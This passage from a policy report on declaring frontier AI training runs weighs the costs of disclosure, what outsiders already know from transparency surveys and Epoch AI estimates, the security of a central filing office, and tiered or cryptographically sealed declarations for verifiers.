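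The estimate also leaves out the government's own time, though a voluntary survey gives some idea of how much that might be. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Companies that took part had four weeks to answer, with up to two more on request. After seeing their draft scores, they corrected or clarified an average of 19 answers each. The researchers took a year to produce the edition, including designing the questions. Officials with a new set of filings every quarter would have to work much faster, which is a good reason to keep the form short and define its units.

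Companies' reasons for refusing the survey are some evidence of how they see the burden. The researchers approached 23 companies, and only seven submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, which is hard to believe, because the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses. A third said it did not see itself as an AI developer. None of these would be a good excuse under a law that applied only to the largest training runs.

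A small developer would have a better case for objecting to the cost. IBM, which got the highest score in the survey's history, said that the final pre-training run of its Granite 3 8B model cost $2 million. Paperwork costing $67,000 would add more than 3% to that, compared with 0.03% for the specimen run. A compute threshold spares small developers this expense.

### Facts the developer already holds

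Belfield argues that declaring adds little work because companies already have all the information he wants them to share. They plan a frontier run long in advance and know when, where and how they will carry it out. This is convincing for summary figures, since a company that books 100,000 chips for 90 days will have recorded both numbers.

This is less true of a developer that rents its machines. Wan and colleagues point out that it would need its cloud company to supply the energy figures. Two items on Belfield's list, the cluster's energy source and its total computing power, are also facts about the supplier's building. A regulator can instead ask the supplier directly.

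Sealed verification costs more than paperwork because it needs equipment and staff that developers don't yet have. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for a trusted cluster of 1,000 would cost about $31 million, not counting the building, guards or engineers. Several developers could share that cost. The zero-knowledge system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would add an estimated 2 to 10% to the cost of each run. For the specimen, at the rental price, that is $9 million to $43 million, more than a hundred times the cost of the paperwork. Two governments that feared each other's models might still consider it a small price.

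### What outsiders already know

Declaring an item does a developer less competitive harm if rivals can already find it out. The survey by Wan and colleagues, which covered each company's flagship model as of May 2025, shows that developers volunteer little information.

| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
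| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Who provided the computing power | 9 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed their compute, and neither trains the largest models. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, failed a question on basic properties such as the model's size. The researchers had an AI agent search for information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. It found extra material for at most one question per company on data, compute and training methods, so the facts are probably unpublished rather than hard to find.

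The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. That fall overstates the change, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but neither in 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. In 2025, developers did not release the training code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, whose weights anyone can download, and none came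 with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

Wan and colleagues suggest that developers are secretive about data because of copyright lawsuits, and about compute because they see it as a competitive advantage. They also stress that companies can choose to disclose, since IBM answered every question about data, compute and methods. But IBM is a weak precedent for a frontier developer, because its rivals learn little of value from the details of a $2 million run.

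Outsiders can fill some of the gaps with estimates. Epoch AI labels the figures in its database of models "confident" if they might be off by a factor of 3, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 30. A confident estimate of the specimen's compute could therefore be anywhere from 1.0 × 10²⁶ to 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Once such an estimate existed, a rival would learn almost nothing new from a public statement that the run used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would learn a good deal from the exact figure. Before the run, even the broad range would give a rival new information, because outsiders have no model to study.

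The gaps in the same database show which facts are hardest to get. Epoch AI has a parameter count for 64% of its 3,731 models, training compute for 38%, the number of chips for 23%, training time for 15% and utilisation for only 2%. The database covers decades of models and includes Epoch's own estimates, so these percentages are not disclosure rates for today's leading developers. But utilisation is also the figure a verifier most needs the developer's help to get, so declaring it would help the check most while also revealing the most to a rival.

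Large sites are much harder to keep secret. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an outside estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power each leading developer uses, but cautions in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that such figures are more tentative than its usual data. Financial rules make other facts public. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Epoch AI took their spending on research compute from the listing documents.

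A declaration is useful to a verifier even when a good estimate exists, because the developer is answerable for the figure it declares, whereas a regulator can't fine the developer for an error in a research institute's estimate.

### One office with everyone's plans

In a single draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive," asked the public how to collect and store it, and told companies to send their quarterly notices by email. A year earlier, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China had broken into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, who oversees the bureau.

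A thief who stole the filings of 15 companies could compare their plans, whereas the specimen declaration alone would reveal only one company's. The notices would show whose model would be ready first, and the answers to the bureau's questions would show which company protected its weights least well. Without the office, a spy would have to break into 15 companies to learn as much. If the office had a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%.

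If someone stole the declarations, the damage would depend on how much detail the office held. Most summary figures soon go out of date, but job logs could help a rival for longer. Fingerprints of files would be nearly useless to a thief.

So an office can protect developers by holding less of their information. It could keep the summary figures and the logs' fingerprints, and leave the logs themselves with the developer. It could also store each company's security measures on a separate system from its sites and dates, so that a thief would need to breach both to plan an attack. It could delete the security answers once they were out of date. The EU already keeps its central store small by leaving most of its form in the provider's files until the AI Office asks for it, but without fingerprints a provider could rewrite the file undetected before handing it over.

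### Ranges and delays

Declaring a range hides the exact figure from whoever receives the declaration. If the recipient is the verifier, the range also makes the check weaker. The table shows three ways of stating the specimen's compute total. The last column gives roughly how much computation the developer could move to a different model without making the declared figure false.

| Total given to the verifier | True totals that would fit | Width of the range |
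|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.05 to 3.15 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 to 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 to 7.8 × 10²⁶ (the most the chips could do) | 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A range is enough to show that a run passed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as long as one edge of the range falls on the threshold. For compute accounting, the verifier needs two significant figures, because rounding to one could hide an entire run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

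Giving the public a range and the verifier the exact figure doesn't weaken the official check. It prevents outside researchers from noticing a modest misstatement, but they would probably have missed it anyway, because even their confident estimates can be off by a factor of three.

If the verifier gets the figures at once and the public gets them a year later, officials can still visit during the run and testers can still plan their work. If the verifier also had to wait a year, neither would be possible, and the developer may have deleted the logs by then.

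A rule could require publication when the model is released or 12 months after the run ends, whichever comes first. The 12-month limit would cover models that a company uses in-house but never sells. Even a short delay has a downside for the public because, as Belfield points out, schools, universities and job centres could use advance notice of a powerful model to prepare. A government could give them a general warning without naming the company or the date.

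### Confidentiality law and tiers of access

Under the Defense Production Act, which the American proposal relied on, the government may not publish what companies submit unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. Officials still see every figure under such a law, so they can check declarations just as well. But the law doesn't protect the figures from foreign spies, and it prevents anyone outside the government from judging whether officials are doing their job.

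Publishing totals for the whole industry would help outsiders a little, but with so few companies it can reveal individual companies' answers. If only two companies had runs above the threshold and the regulator published their combined compute, each could subtract its own and learn the other's. The regulator could more safely publish how many declarations it received, how many it questioned and how many the companies then amended.

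With tiers, each reader sees a different version of the declaration, as Belfield proposes for security measures. For the dates, compute, data, expected capability and location, he describes the commercial risk and the public benefit but leaves governments and companies to weigh them. One way to divide the specimen is as follows.

| Item | Public, after a delay | Home government | International body |
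|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chips and site | Country | Address, chip model and number | Address, chip model and number |
| Dates | Year the run ended | Exact dates | Exact dates |
| Data | Types of source | Token counts and restricted categories | Restricted categories, and a fingerprint of the dataset |
| Security | Statement that it is adequate | Full measures | Nothing |
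| Dangerous abilities | Summary | Full results | Verdict of a sealed test |

The home government can make every check that the figures allow. The international body gets the exact compute, chips and dates, even if these are sensitive, because under a treaty between rivals the home government may be helping the developer to cheat. If the body received only ranges, it would depend on the state it was meant to check. It doesn't need to know the developer's security measures, which matter a great deal to a thief but don't help to show what the chips were training.

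If access is tiered, a developer could tell different readers different things. To prevent this, the developer could file one full declaration and let the home government produce the public version from it. The international body shouldn't rely on a copy the home government has edited, so the developer would need to send that body its part directly, with a fingerprint that both offices could compare.

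Companies sometimes worry that sharing commercial plans could break competition law. Belfield thinks it should not, provided they share the plans with a government or the public rather than privately with a few competitors.

### Answers that stay sealed

A developer can also commit to its answers without revealing them. It writes the full declaration, gives the verifier a cryptographic hash of it, and shows the verifier the declaration itself only if a dispute arises. A leak from the verifier's office would then expose almost nothing.

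The developer has to add a long random number to each answer before calculating its fingerprint. A compute total between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, given to two significant figures, has only 180 possible values. Without the random number, anyone who obtained the fingerprint of that answer could calculate the fingerprints of all 180 values and see which one matched.

The verifier can't compare the hardware and architecture estimates, plan a visit or add up chip-hours until the sealed file is opened. With no figures to question, the verifier would also have to wait for a whistleblower, an intelligence report or a suspicious electricity bill before starting a dispute. Sealing is therefore a poor way to handle the compute total or the address, but it suits details that the verifier needs only after something looks wrong, such as job logs, the full list of data sources and the training settings.

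Random openings would recover part of the loss. If a developer filed a false sealed record every quarter and the verifier opened each record with a probability of 10%, the verifier would have about a 34% chance of opening at least one of them in a year. With a probability of 25%, that chance would rise to about 68%. The verifier would still need other evidence to recognise the lie. The rules would also have to treat a lost file or random number as a failure to declare, because otherwise developers with something to hide could avoid scrutiny by losing them.
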